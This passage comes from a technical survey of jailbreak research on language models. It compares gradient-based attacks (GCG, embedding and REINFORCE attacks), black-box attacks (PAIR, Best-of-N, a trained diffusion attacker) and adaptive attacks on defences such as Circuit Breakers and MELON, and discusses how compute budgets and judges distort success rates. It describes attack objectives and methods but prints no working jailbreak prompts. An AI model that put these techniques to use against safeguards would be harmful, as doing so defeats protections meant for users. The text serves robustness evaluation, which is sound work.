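An attacker can also optimise embeddings directly instead of choosing tokens. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) kept the model's weights frozen and added to the input a few vectors that could take any value. They optimised a separate attack for each request and got at least one apparent success for 99.4% to 100% of requests on every model they tested, sometimes with a single added vector. Checking the replies repeatedly during the optimisation raised the success rate. On Llama 2, the rate was 68.5% if they checked only when the chosen opening first appeared, and 100% if they counted a success at any point.

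Embedding attacks are stronger than GCG because they don't have to choose among tokens. The resulting vectors generally don't match any token, so an attacker can't send them as text to a chat product. The attacker has to run the model and feed the vectors into it directly. Someone with that access could also retrain the model, but Schwinn and colleagues found that embedding attacks needed less computation and succeeded at least as often.

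### Rewarding harmful replies

All the attacks described so far minimise the token-forcing loss or a similar loss. Even a perfect optimiser can fail to elicit a harmful reply this way, because the model can give the chosen opening and then continue harmlessly. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which GCG found a suffix that gave the chosen opening a probability of more than 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model completed the reply harmlessly. *TAO-Attack* describes similar failures, such as a program that names a dangerous function but implements it safely.

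One remedy is to add terms to the loss. *TAO-Attack* first penalises refusals that follow the opening. Once the opening appears reliably, it penalises whatever harmless continuation the model is writing, so that the search moves on to something else. In the paper's tests on Llama 2 7B, this attack reached a 100% success rate, against 54% for GCG. The attack also changes how GCG picks tokens, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the new loss.

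Geisler and colleagues replace the objective altogether. Their attack, REINFORCE-GCG, tries to maximise

E[R(y)],

the average reward over the replies y that the model might give to the prompt. A judge provides the reward R, which runs from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. If the judge's scores are accurate probabilities, this average is simply the chance of a harmful reply, which is what the attacker wanted all along. No particular opening is necessary.

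The attack can't compute this average directly, because there are far too many possible replies. At each step it uses up to four: a prepared opening, a random reply, the reply made of the most likely tokens, and the most likely harmful reply found so far. It compares each reply's reward with the average of the others. Suppose the four rewards are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first is 0.8 above the average of the rest, so the attack favours suffixes that make it more likely. Each of the others is about 0.27 below, so it favours suffixes that make them less likely. (The actual method includes a small correction for when all the replies are harmful or all are harmless.)

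Ordinary GCG succeeded on 2% of 200 HarmBench behaviours against a version of Llama 3 8B with "circuit breakers", a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal states when it begins to produce harmful content. REINFORCE-GCG, which uses the new objective, succeeded on 23%. When Geisler and colleagues replaced the prepared opening with harmful replies from the undefended model, the success rate rose to 50%, but only for behaviours on which they had already broken the undefended model.

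Swapping tokens at random, without any gradient, and using the new objective to choose among the results easily beat ordinary GCG on Llama 3 8B. Gradients helped when everything else stayed the same, but the new objective helped more in this experiment.

The HarmBench judge supplied both the reward and the final verdict, so the attack could exploit the judge's mistakes, as PAIR could with Llama Guard. But Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic problem in a random sample of replies.

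### Searching with token probabilities alone

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, showed that random swaps could be enough even when the attacker can see only the model's log-probabilities (grey-box access) and not its weights. Their method changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in a 25-token suffix. It keeps the change if the model becomes more likely to start its reply with one chosen agreeable word. Otherwise it undoes the change and tries again, for up to 10,000 iterations.

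Zou and colleagues had warned against targeting only the first word. Andriushchenko and colleagues avoided the problem by placing the request and suffix inside a long, hand-written template that specifies the structure of the reply. They adapted the template for some models, and often started the search from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request. They reported success, as judged by GPT-4, on all 50 test requests for many models of the time, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o.

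Some of these results didn't depend on random search. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the template reached 100% without it. The Claude models didn't provide log-probabilities, so the team had to jailbreak them by other means, such as using a feature of Anthropic's interface to write the start of the model's reply themselves.

Andriushchenko and colleagues' most informative result may be the one for R2D2, which the HarmBench team had trained against GCG. GCG had succeeded on it only 5.9% of the time. They used random search and a different template, which included an example of the unwanted behaviour, and jailbroke it on all 50 requests. The two tests used different requests and judges, but those differences are hardly enough to explain such a gap.

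### What a white-box score means

A white-box score shows how well one optimiser did on one objective for one set of weights, within a given budget. Geisler and colleagues' 2025 experiments make this concrete, because they ran GCG and PGD with both objectives on the same 200 HarmBench behaviours:

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, chosen opening | 32% | 35% |
| GCG, reward from a judge | 56% | 73% |
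| PGD, chosen opening | 17% | 57% |
| PGD, reward from a judge | 22% | 69% |

In the first row, the two models look about equally robust. In the third row, which has the same objective but a different optimiser, Llama 3 looks more than three times as vulnerable as Llama 2. PGD also had more tokens available, but the models were the same throughout. Each figure is a lower bound, so the highest figure for each model is the most informative.

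A low score doesn't show that a model is robust, because one of the other 10⁹⁰ or so suffixes might have worked. An embedding attack, which isn't restricted to real tokens, can also score low if its settings are weak. In the original evaluation of circuit breakers, an embedding attack succeeded only 9.6% of the time on Llama 3 8B. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) attacked the same defended model with a different optimiser and different starting vectors, and the success rate rose to 51.7% with no extra computation. When they also checked 20 replies per request during the attack, it reached 100%. They regard embedding attacks as unrealistically strong for testing proprietary models but useful as a sanity check, because if an attack with this much freedom appears to fail, there may be a problem with the attack itself.

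Small budgets cause the same problem. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG for 200 steps with 100 candidates per step, 20,000 in total, or 8% of a standard run. With GPT-4o as the judge, the attack succeeded on 62.6% of AdvBench requests for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and on 4% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They take this as a sign that larger models are more robust to GCG. That may be true, but such a short search could also have stopped too early on the larger model. In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), GCG needed 19.8 times as much computation to reach the same level of risk on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as on the 0.5-billion one.

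Better optimisers keep appearing. *Claudini* reports tests on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that screens messages for other models. With equal computation, the best existing method got past it for 48% of harmful requests, while an algorithm designed by AI agents did so for 80%. *TAO-Attack*'s method, which had a 100% success rate on Llama 2, managed 30% on this model. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based attacks "still unreliable" and generally recommend attacks that work directly on text, although their own gradient-based attack had a 96% success rate against one of the 12 defences they tested.

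## Why do white-box attacks often succeed less than black-box ones?

In principle, white-box attackers should always do at least as well as black-box ones, since they can run the same attacks. Yet in published tests, GCG, a white-box algorithm, often scores lower than attacks that use only the model's replies. This can happen because the tests measure particular algorithms, whereas an attacker can choose any method. A low GCG score reveals something about the model if the cause is that the model's gradients are useless to the attack, but very little if the algorithm is weak. Researchers who attacked image classifiers in the late 2010s faced the same question, and they usually suspected that the cause was the model's gradients.

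### What the ordering meant for image classifiers

An image classifier assigns a label to a picture, and an attacker tries to change the label by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Pixels are numbers, so the attacker can follow the gradient directly, repeatedly nudging every pixel in the direction that helps change the label. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that white-box attacks could generally break undefended classifiers completely, whatever their size.

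Some defences stopped gradient-based attacks without making the classifier more robust, an effect called gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the classifier processes the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Slightly altered images that fool the classifier may still exist, but the attack can't use the gradient to find them.

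*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference that were all said to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on gradient masking. Some used steps like rounding, which have no useful gradient. Others transformed each image at random, so the gradient from one run was misleading for the next. Still others used such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrank to almost zero or became extremely large.

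Attackers could work around each of these. For a rounding step, the attacker runs the defended model as usual but computes the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to follow. For random transformations, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Using such methods, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partially.

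One symptom of gradient masking is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. Masking makes gradients useless, which weakens attacks that depend on them but doesn't affect attacks that ignore them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues made this a standard check in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They wrote that gradient-free attacks should almost always do worse than gradient-based ones, both on average and on each image, and that the opposite result is "strong evidence for gradient masking".

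In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, which made such checks routine. It combines three gradient-based attacks with a gradient-free one called Square, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. A defence that only masks its gradients still has to withstand Square. In *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022), AutoAttack did about as well against the paper's defence as a purely gradient-based attack, which suggests that the gradient-free part found little that the gradient-based attacks missed. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) adds another check, which is that the classifier's accuracy should fall to zero as the attacker is allowed to change pixels more.

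Even for images, black-box attacks sometimes outperformed white-box ones. *Square Attack* (2019) reports that its gradient-free method did so on two well-known robust classifiers of handwritten digits. Many earlier papers had attacked these classifiers, mostly with gradients and with no limit on computation. A better black-box result was therefore a reason to look more closely, and sometimes the cause turned out to be a weak white-box attack.

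The rule is even less informative for language models. In most image tests, both attackers had to choose from the same set of slightly altered pictures and differed only in what they knew, but the standard attacks on language models also differ in what they may write. GCG adds a short suffix and leaves the harmful request unchanged, whereas PAIR can rewrite the whole message and Best-of-N scrambles the request itself. PAIR can therefore find prompts that GCG could never produce, however good its gradients are.

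Checking an attack by removing its restrictions doesn't carry over from image classifiers to language models either. An unrestricted attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so if such an attack fails, the attack or the test must be faulty. But Schwinn and colleagues point out that automated attacks on language models can fail even without restrictions, unless people put in considerable manual work. A tester who sees a low success rate therefore has no equally simple way to tell a faulty attack from a robust model.

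### Both kinds of attack on the same behaviours

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch et al., 2026) argues that language models need an equivalent of AutoAttack, and proposes a black-box method as a step towards one. It compares attacks on the 100 behaviours from JailbreakBench, with 60 used to train the proposed attack and 40 held out. Each attack gets 512 replies per behaviour. A behaviour counts as broken if the StrongREJECT judge scores at least one reply above 0.8 out of 1, a strict threshold chosen to reduce false positives.

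Their own attack is called Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO). It trains an attacker model using nothing but the target's replies. The attacker is a diffusion language model, which begins with a row of blanks and gradually fills them in, instead of writing from left to right. Training runs in cycles:

1. The attacker writes 32-token prompts for the training behaviours, the target replies, and StrongREJECT scores the replies.
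2. For each behaviour, the algorithm pairs some of the highest-scoring prompts with some of the lowest-scoring ones.
3. Training adjusts the attacker's weights to make prompts like the first of each pair more likely and prompts like the second less likely.
4. The improved attacker writes a new batch, and the next cycle begins.

Limbach and colleagues trained one attacker for each target. These are some of their results on the 60 training behaviours:

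| Target | GCG (white-box) | PAIR (black-box) | Best-of-N (black-box) | IHO (black-box, trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 68% | 45% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% | 83% | 50% | 87% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 33% | 73% | 73% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0% | 5% | 5% | 62% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10% | 5% | 0% | 55% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 2% | 15% | 0% | 57% |

The last three targets are models with extra training against attacks. One uses Circuit Breakers, which the previous section described. The other two were trained to behave safely while an algorithm perturbed their internal states or input embeddings.

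GCG clearly beats Best-of-N on both Qwen models, where it is level with PAIR, and it beats PAIR on Llama-3-8B. But on Llama-3-8B, Best-of-N succeeded on 73% of behaviours by scrambling text at random, while GCG succeeded on 53% with full access to the weights. Deliberate gradient masking is unlikely to explain this gap, because nobody had added a special defence to the model. Anyone with the weights can also run Best-of-N, so white-box attackers can succeed on at least 73% of these behaviours on Llama-3-8B, whatever GCG's score.

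With only 60 behaviours, some of these gaps could be due to chance. GCG and PAIR differ by a single behaviour on Qwen2.5-7B. The 20-point gap between GCG and Best-of-N on Llama-3-8B has a 95% margin of error of about 17 points, if the two results are treated as independent. Neither attack learned anything from the training set, so they can also be compared over all 100 behaviours. GCG broke about 56 of these and Best-of-N about 73, a gap of 17 points with a margin of error of about 13. Best-of-N is probably better on this model, but how much better is uncertain. On Circuit Breakers, IHO's lead over GCG is far too large to be due to chance.

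The "512 replies" also mean something different for each attack. Limbach and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps and sampled 50 replies at each step, but counted only the last 512, so an earlier success didn't count unless it recurred. For PAIR, they started 512 conversations and stopped each after one prompt. PAIR is meant to revise its prompt after a refusal, but this version never does. It still did better on Qwen2.5-7B than the standard version, which scored 60% with 90 queries.

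IHO's budget doesn't seem to include its training. At the paper's settings, training takes six cycles of 15,360 prompts, or about 1,500 prompts in total for each of the 60 behaviours. Limbach and colleagues also compared their own extensively tuned method with other people's attacks in mostly standard settings, and they used StrongREJECT both to train the attacker and to score the results. On the held-out behaviours, training raised the attack's success rate on Circuit Breakers from 25% to 72% according to StrongREJECT, but only from 50% to 60% according to HarmBench's judge, which wasn't used in training. A human check also lowered the success rates. The trained attack almost certainly beats GCG on this defence, but how much the training itself helped is less clear.

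The threshold affects the other attacks too. If a score of 0.5 counts as success, PAIR succeeds on 48% of behaviours against Circuit Breakers, Best-of-N on 55% and GCG on 7%. At 0.8, all three rates are close to zero. A tester using the lower threshold would conclude that simple black-box attacks defeat this defence and GCG doesn't, but the results at the higher threshold suggest that none of the three gets much useful help from the model.

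### Searching over tokens

GCG may score low because text is much harder to search than images. Schwinn and colleagues think current automated attacks therefore make models look more robust than they are, since the attacks' success rates are often well below 100% even on undefended models.

Embedding attacks test this fairly directly, because they follow gradients as GCG does but aren't limited to real tokens. They succeeded on nearly every request in one study, as the previous section described, so removing that restriction makes a very large difference. But they also have far more freedom than any text prompt, so their success doesn't prove that a better search over tokens would do equally well.

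Black-box attacks sometimes succeed more often than white-box ones because they change prompts in different ways. The discreteness of tokens can't fully explain the difference, since black-box attacks have to write tokens too. GCG uses gradients to choose single-token swaps. It can't turn the request into a scene from a novel this way, because that would mean changing dozens of tokens at once, and most of the intermediate versions would be nonsense. A language model that writes prompts can make such a change in one step. Best-of-N makes simpler changes, but they alter the request itself, which GCG leaves unchanged.

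### Searching for the wrong thing

GCG also looks for something slightly different from what the attacker wants, since a reply can open agreeably and still be harmless.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, tested how much this matters. Their attack edits the words of a request, for instance by substituting synonyms or swapping neighbours, and keeps the ten best prompts after each of 20 rounds. They ran it on 100 requests against Llama-2-7B with four different ways of deciding which prompts were best. HarmBench's classifier then judged the results:

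| How the search scored prompts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| At random | 1% |
| By how many words of the request appeared in the reply | 2% |
| By the probability of an agreeable opening | 8% |
| By the harmfulness of the full reply | 59% |

The third version needed the model's token probabilities, but it did much worse than the fourth, which needed only the model's text, because it used the probabilities to optimise a poor substitute for the attack's goal. Both versions took about 82 seconds per request.

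Wu and colleagues describe the third version as GCG's own objective, but the comparison isn't quite fair because their target was a short agreeable phrase, whereas GCG's standard target also restates the request. They had also tuned the search for the harmfulness score by adjusting how often it used each kind of edit. Both choices probably exaggerate the difference.

The REINFORCE experiments by Geisler and colleagues are a fairer test of GCG, because they used it as the optimiser with both objectives. On Llama 3 8B, switching to the judge's reward raised GCG's success rate by 38 points, with the same access to the model. Geisler and colleagues used different behaviours and a different judge from Limbach and colleagues, but a gain of this size would be more than enough to reverse the order of GCG and Best-of-N on the same model.

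A smaller change to the objective can have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues also tested DSN, an attack that adds a penalty for refusal words to the usual loss. On Llama-2-7B, DSN broke 54% of AdvBench behaviours, compared with 21% for PAIR. On the larger Llama-2-13B, DSN broke 18% and PAIR 26%. So attacks that optimise a loss can also beat PAIR, but a change that works on one model may not work on another in the same family.

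### Training against gradient attacks

A defence may also do well against GCG because its developers trained it on GCG or a similar attack. Carlini and colleagues warned image researchers in 2019 that a model can overfit to the attack used in its training, so testing with the same attack is likely to overestimate its robustness, even if that attack was the strongest one available beforehand.

The clearest example for language models is R2D2, which resisted GCG after being trained against it but had no defence against a template combined with random search. The white-box attack's low success rate came largely from that training.

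This explains less about the three defences in the comparison by Limbach and colleagues. Ordinary black-box attacks should have kept working if the defences' training had only blocked gradient attacks, but Best-of-N's success rate fell from 73% on Llama-3-8B to 5% on Circuit Breakers and 0% on the other two defences. Against latent adversarial training, GCG did better than Best-of-N. The training seems to have stopped most attacks in their standard form, whatever access they require.

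Gradient masking doesn't fully explain the results on Circuit Breakers either. The embedding attack by Schwinn and Geisler relies on gradients and succeeded, so the defence evidently didn't make them useless. It may still have made them harder to follow, since an earlier embedding attack with weaker settings mostly failed.

### Adaptation and effort

Nasr and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on what happens when attackers do adjust their methods. They studied 12 defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. They chose a suitable attack for each, tuned it and gave it a large budget, and broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Against one defence, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time, while their search succeeded 96% of the time.

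Only two of the 12 results concern jailbreaks as this field usually defines them. The other ten concern prompt injection. The two problems are similar enough for the general lesson to carry over to jailbreaks, but the exact percentages may not.

The automated attacks all repeatedly propose prompts, score them, select the best and update the method. In the reinforcement learning version, an attacker model runs 32 sessions for each sample, with five attempts per session and feedback after each attempt. It also receives the methods section of the paper that describes the defence.

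The two jailbreak defences were Circuit Breakers and RPO (Robust Prompt Optimization), which adds optimised text to the model's prompt to discourage harmful answers. Reinforcement learning succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and 98% of the time against RPO. GCG succeeded 96% of the time against RPO. Although Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks unreliable in general, an ordinary implementation of GCG did about as well as their best method against RPO. They didn't try GCG on any other defence, so this result doesn't show how it would have done on the harder ones. RPO may be weak, since the types of attack that broke it also work without it.

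The reinforcement learning attack needed grey-box access in these two tests, so it wasn't strictly black-box. Its score combined a judge's verdict with the probability the target model gave to a chosen harmful text. That probability is closely related to the token-forcing loss, which may be a poor goal on its own but still shows when an attack is getting closer to succeeding.

Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker as much as access to the model's internals. MELON, a prompt injection defence, runs a model twice, the second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's request. If the model tries to take the same actions both times, injected instructions are probably the cause. A search without any information about this defence succeeded 76% of the time. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search the paper and the implementation, it found instructions that took effect only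 in the real run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

Human attackers did better still. On a selected set of prompt injection tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while people competing for $20,000 in prizes collectively solved every task. They had no gradients and only limited feedback, but more than 500 of them took part.

Circuit Breakers is a useful case for separating access from adaptation, because several groups have attacked it in both standard and adapted ways:

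| Attack and access | Standard version | Adapted version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (white-box) | 2% | 23%, with a judge's reward | Geisler and colleagues |
| Embedding attack (white-box) | 9.6% | 100%, with a new optimiser and more replies | Schwinn and Geisler |
| Prompts from a diffusion model (black-box) | 32% | 62%, after training on the target | Limbach and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning (grey-box) | No result | 100% | Nasr and colleagues |

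The rows use different behaviours, judges and budgets, so their results aren't comparable. Within each row, the attacker's access stays the same, and adaptation adds 21 to 90 points. Among the adapted attacks, those with more access don't consistently succeed more often. Adaptation and effort therefore explain more of these results than access does. Access still matters because it determines which adaptations are possible. For example, optimising embeddings requires the weights.

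Running white-box attacks for too few steps probably also contributed to their poor reputation. *LLM Jailbreak Attack versus Defense Techniques* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared nine attacks on three models and concluded that white-box attacks did worse than ready-made templates. But it stopped every attack that generates its own prompts after 75 steps. That is plenty for PAIR, which normally makes at most three attempts in a conversation, but only 15% of a standard GCG run.

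### How much of the gap was weak optimisers?

If the standard algorithms are weak, better ones should raise white-box scores without any change in access or objective, and *Claudini* provides evidence that they do. In a test on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, the best of 33 existing methods succeeded on 47.5% of 40 harmful requests, while the best algorithm designed by AI agents succeeded on 80%.

This is a good test of the optimiser in particular. The model's job is to label messages as safe or unsafe, and the attack tries to force the complete verdict that a harmful message is safe. Producing the chosen text is therefore the same thing as succeeding, so the usual objection to the token-forcing loss doesn't apply. Methods that reached a lower loss on the test requests also had higher success rates:

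| Method | Average loss on test requests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| TAO | 1.23 | 30% |
| MAC | 1.02 | 40% |
| I-GCG, the best existing method | 0.91 | 48% |
| Best algorithm from the agents' first run | 0.37 | 75% |
| Best algorithm from the agents' second run | 0.23 | 80% |

The agents mostly recombined and tuned known techniques, which suggests that human researchers could have achieved much of the improvement by working more on their existing methods. This makes the result more damaging to earlier white-box scores. In a separate test of pure optimisation, automatically tuning the existing methods' settings also helped, but much less than the agents' redesigns.

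The 80% figure is probably a little too high. Each run produced about 100 versions, and the reported one had the highest success rate on the test requests, so its score may be partly luck. The best existing method was chosen the same way, but from only 33. But two independent runs reached 75% and 80% with different algorithms, so luck can't account for most of the 32.5-point gain. The test covers only one model with an unusual task, so the gain may not be the same for every chat model. Still, it shows that a white-box score can be more than 30 points too low even when the tester uses the best published algorithm.

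## How can the difficulty of different attacks be compared?

Two attacks can have very different success rates only because testers allowed one of them more queries or computation. Giving every attack the same number of queries or steps may not correct for this, because a step can mean one reply from the target in one attack and hundreds of runs of the network in another.

### Why a query isn't a common unit

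A template attack needs one reply from the target model per attempt. PAIR also runs an attacker model and a judge on each attempt. A standard GCG step computes a gradient and runs 512 forward passes, usually without generating a reply.

Researchers compare attacks on one scale by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) estimates these counts for attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. Writing a 256-token reply takes about 3.8 trillion FLOPs, and a GCG step takes about 330 trillion, roughly as much as 90 replies. A PAIR step takes as much computation as 25 to 35 replies when the attacker is the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna (the paper gives two slightly different figures). The 512 passes in a GCG step take less computation than 512 replies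 because each pass covers only about 40 tokens, by this arithmetic.

A standard GCG run of 500 steps uses about as much computation as generating 45,000 replies. A tester who gives GCG 500 steps and Best-of-N 500 samples therefore gives GCG about 90 times as much computation.

### Pricing an attack in FLOPs

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues build a way of comparing attacks on this kind of accounting. They use a standard approximation: running a model with N parameters over L tokens takes about 2NL FLOPs. For the three attacks they tested, the cost of one step is

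template step = 2 × N_target × L_reply + 2 × N_judge × L_judge

PAIR step = template step + 2 × N_attacker × L_attacker

GCG step = template step + (128 + 3) × 2 × N_target × L_prompt.

Each L is the number of tokens that the corresponding model reads or writes. GCG tries 128 candidates per step in this study, and the 3 stands for the gradient, which takes about as much compute as three forward passes. For a 7-billion-parameter target and a 100-token prompt, the GCG term is about 183 trillion FLOPs. A 250-token reply from the same model takes 3.5 trillion.

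The attack runs for at most λ steps on each request and stops at the first success. Let R(λ) be the share of requests it has broken by then, and C(λ) the average number of FLOPs it has spent per request. The risk-compute curve plots R(λ) against C(λ) as λ increases. To summarise the curve, Ehghaghi and colleagues report the compute needed to reach 50% success:

C@0.5 = the smallest C(λ) for which R(λ) is at least 0.5.

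Suppose an attack is run on four requests and each step takes 10 TFLOPs. It succeeds on one request at the first step and on another at the third, and fails on the other two. After three steps, the attack has used 10 TFLOPs on the first request and 30 on each of the others, an average of 25. It has succeeded on half of the requests, so C@0.5 is 25 TFLOPs. If an attack never succeeds on half of the requests, its C@0.5 is infinite.

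The curve distinguishes a model that complies at once from one that gives in on the tenth try, though both would have an ASR of 100% with a budget of ten. These are the results for two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, on 200 HarmBench behaviours:

| | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to 50%, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 TFLOPs | 15.5 TFLOPs | 8.2 TFLOPs |
| Compute to 50%, 7 billion parameters | 400 TFLOPs | 39 TFLOPs | 23 TFLOPs |
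| Final ASR, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Final ASR, 7 billion parameters | 73% | 97% | 94% |

On the larger model, GCG needed about ten times as much computation as PAIR and 17 times as much as templates, yet it succeeded on fewer behaviours. The results on JailbreakBench, which shares some of its behaviours with HarmBench, were similar, with GCG needing 482 TFLOPs, PAIR 48 and templates 23.

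Safety training can raise the compute needed for one attack and lower it for another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. The training raised the compute PAIR needed from 31 to 45 TFLOPs and barely changed the amount needed for templates. GCG never reached 50% success on the original model but reached it on the safety-trained one with 189 TFLOPs. As a possible explanation, they suggest that the training used attacks in ordinary language, which do not resemble GCG's suffixes.

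### What ten steps can show

Every attack in this study got at most ten steps, which is enough to test the templates fairly, since there were only eight kinds, but not GCG. With 128 candidates per step, GCG could try at most 1,280 suffixes, or 0.5% of a standard run. The attack also aimed for a short agreeable opening instead of GCG's usual target. The study therefore measures the effort behind GCG's early progress, and the 73% is weak evidence of how far GCG could get. An "infinite" cost is just as provisional, since GCG broke 36% of behaviours on the original Qwen3-4B in ten steps and a standard run would have had 490 more.

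The comparison of model sizes has a different weakness, because attacking a larger model takes more compute even if the model is no more robust. The compute GCG needed rose 20-fold from the smaller Qwen2.5 model to the larger one, while the compute the templates needed rose only 2.8-fold. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that a larger model is strongly protected against GCG but nearly as vulnerable as a smaller one to attacks that need little compute. But the larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so it takes 14 times as much compute per token. Much of GCG's increase would have appeared even if the attack had succeeded after the same number of steps on both models. With templates, most of the compute goes to the judge, which has 8 billion parameters whatever the target. A 250-token reply from the smaller model takes about 0.25 TFLOPs, only 3% of the 8.2 TFLOPs in the table. The final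 success rates are better evidence that size helped against GCG, because they don't depend on the compute per step. GCG's success rate fell from 99% to 73%, while the templates' fell only from 99% to 94%.

The totals also don't fit the formulas very well. The paper gives the judge's average input as 1,800 to 2,200 tokens, which would require about 32 TFLOPs per step, more than the 23 it reports for the whole template attack on the 7-billion-parameter model. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it reports that GCG reached 50% with 59 TFLOPs, although a single GCG step should require about 200. The calculation may have used shorter texts or left out part of the first step. GCG probably used far more compute than the other two attacks, but the exact ratios are doubtful, and readers can't reliably convert the totals into numbers of steps.

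PAIR's figures may be too favourable as well. The judge received the rewritten prompt instead of the original request, so it couldn't detect when PAIR had drifted off topic. In the paper's example of a success, PAIR starts with a request about pirated downloads and ends with a guide to sharing open-source software.

### Success as a function of the number of attempts

For attacks that simply try again, the number of attempts is a natural measure of effort. A tester who has collected m replies to one behaviour, k of them harmful, can calculate the expected success rate for any smaller number of attempts n:

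expected success = 1 − C(m − k, n) / C(m, n).

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible selections of n replies that contain no harmful reply. The formula comes from tests of code-writing models, and Limbach and colleagues use it to report results for fewer than their 512 attempts.

Suppose 5 of 512 replies are harmful. One attempt then succeeds 5/512, or about 1%, of the time. With 100 attempts, the chance that all of them miss is

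(412 × 411 × 410 × 409 × 408) / (512 × 511 × 510 × 509 × 508) ≈ 0.34,

so the attack succeeds about 66% of the time. Averaging over all behaviours gives a whole curve of ASR against attempts from a single set of replies.

The formula works only if testers keep sampling after the first success, because otherwise they don't know k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) points out that in the original Best-of-N experiments, Hughes and colleagues drew attempts in batches of 60 and stopped when one succeeded or after 10,000 attempts, so their attempts weren't strictly independent.

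The attempts must also differ from one another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Depth, Not Breadth* that 100 attempts in their own experiment were one attempt repeated, because the attack used a fixed template and the target always output its most likely token. Every reply was real, so nothing looked wrong, but the formula no longer described an attacker's chances. They reran the experiment with random sampling and now recommend checking how many of the replies are distinct.

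The average share of individual attempts that a defence stops can be a badly misleading measure of how well it resists an attacker who keeps trying. Zhang and colleagues tested two defences on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. One, an instruction to the model to assess each request before answering, stopped 99.8% of individual attempts. The other, a separate classifier, stopped 95.6%. Yet within 100 attempts the attacker succeeded on 12 of 100 behaviours against the first defence and 10 against the second. The classifier probably failed repeatedly on a few behaviours, while the other defence failed rarely but on many different ones.

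### Dividing computation between searching and sampling

Since a GCG step takes as much compute as generating 90 replies, an attacker might do better with fewer steps and more replies. Beyer and colleagues tested this on the first 100 HarmBench behaviours with four small open models and five attacks, including GCG and PAIR. They ran each attack as usual, saved the prompt from every step, and then sampled many replies to each saved prompt. They could then calculate how well any split of compute between steps and replies would have worked.

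With the same computation, sampling more replies raised the attack success rate by up to 37 percentage points. In some cases, an attack that sampled more replies matched the standard version's result with about a hundredth of the computation. Matching it with the least computation usually took 100 to 200 replies. A standard GCG run samples a single reply at the end, which uses less than 0.01% of its computation.

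Asking plainly, with no attack at all, was surprisingly effective on some models:

| Model | 1 reply | 10 replies | 100 replies | 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 31% | 44% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 1% | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Llama 2 7B with extra safety training | 0% | 2% | 4% | 9% |

On Llama 3.1 8B, GCG with one reply at the end succeeded on 32% of behaviours, while repeating the plain request 1,000 times succeeded on 61%. GCG's 250 steps used as much compute as about 23,000 replies. But searching is still worthwhile on more resistant models. On the specially trained Llama 2, GCG followed by 50 replies succeeded on 37% of behaviours, far more than repeating the plain request 1,000 times.

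The number of replies can also change which model looks safer. With one reply, GCG's success rate was 25% on Gemma 3 1B and 32% on Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 replies, the rates were 73% and 65%, which made Gemma the less robust model. The reversal remained after Beyer and colleagues corrected for the estimated number of successes that were errors by the judge.

Only GCG's prompts and, to a lesser extent, PAIR's consistently improved from one step to the next. Much of what other attacks gain from more steps may therefore come from having more chances to succeed. This would help explain why the version of PAIR that Limbach and colleagues tested did well without ever revising a prompt. How the attacker distributes the samples seems to matter less. Drawing them all from the final prompt worked about as well as spreading them over the run, and *Escaping Alignment* notes that sampling several replies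 per altered prompt didn't make Best-of-N more efficient either.

### Predicting success at larger budgets

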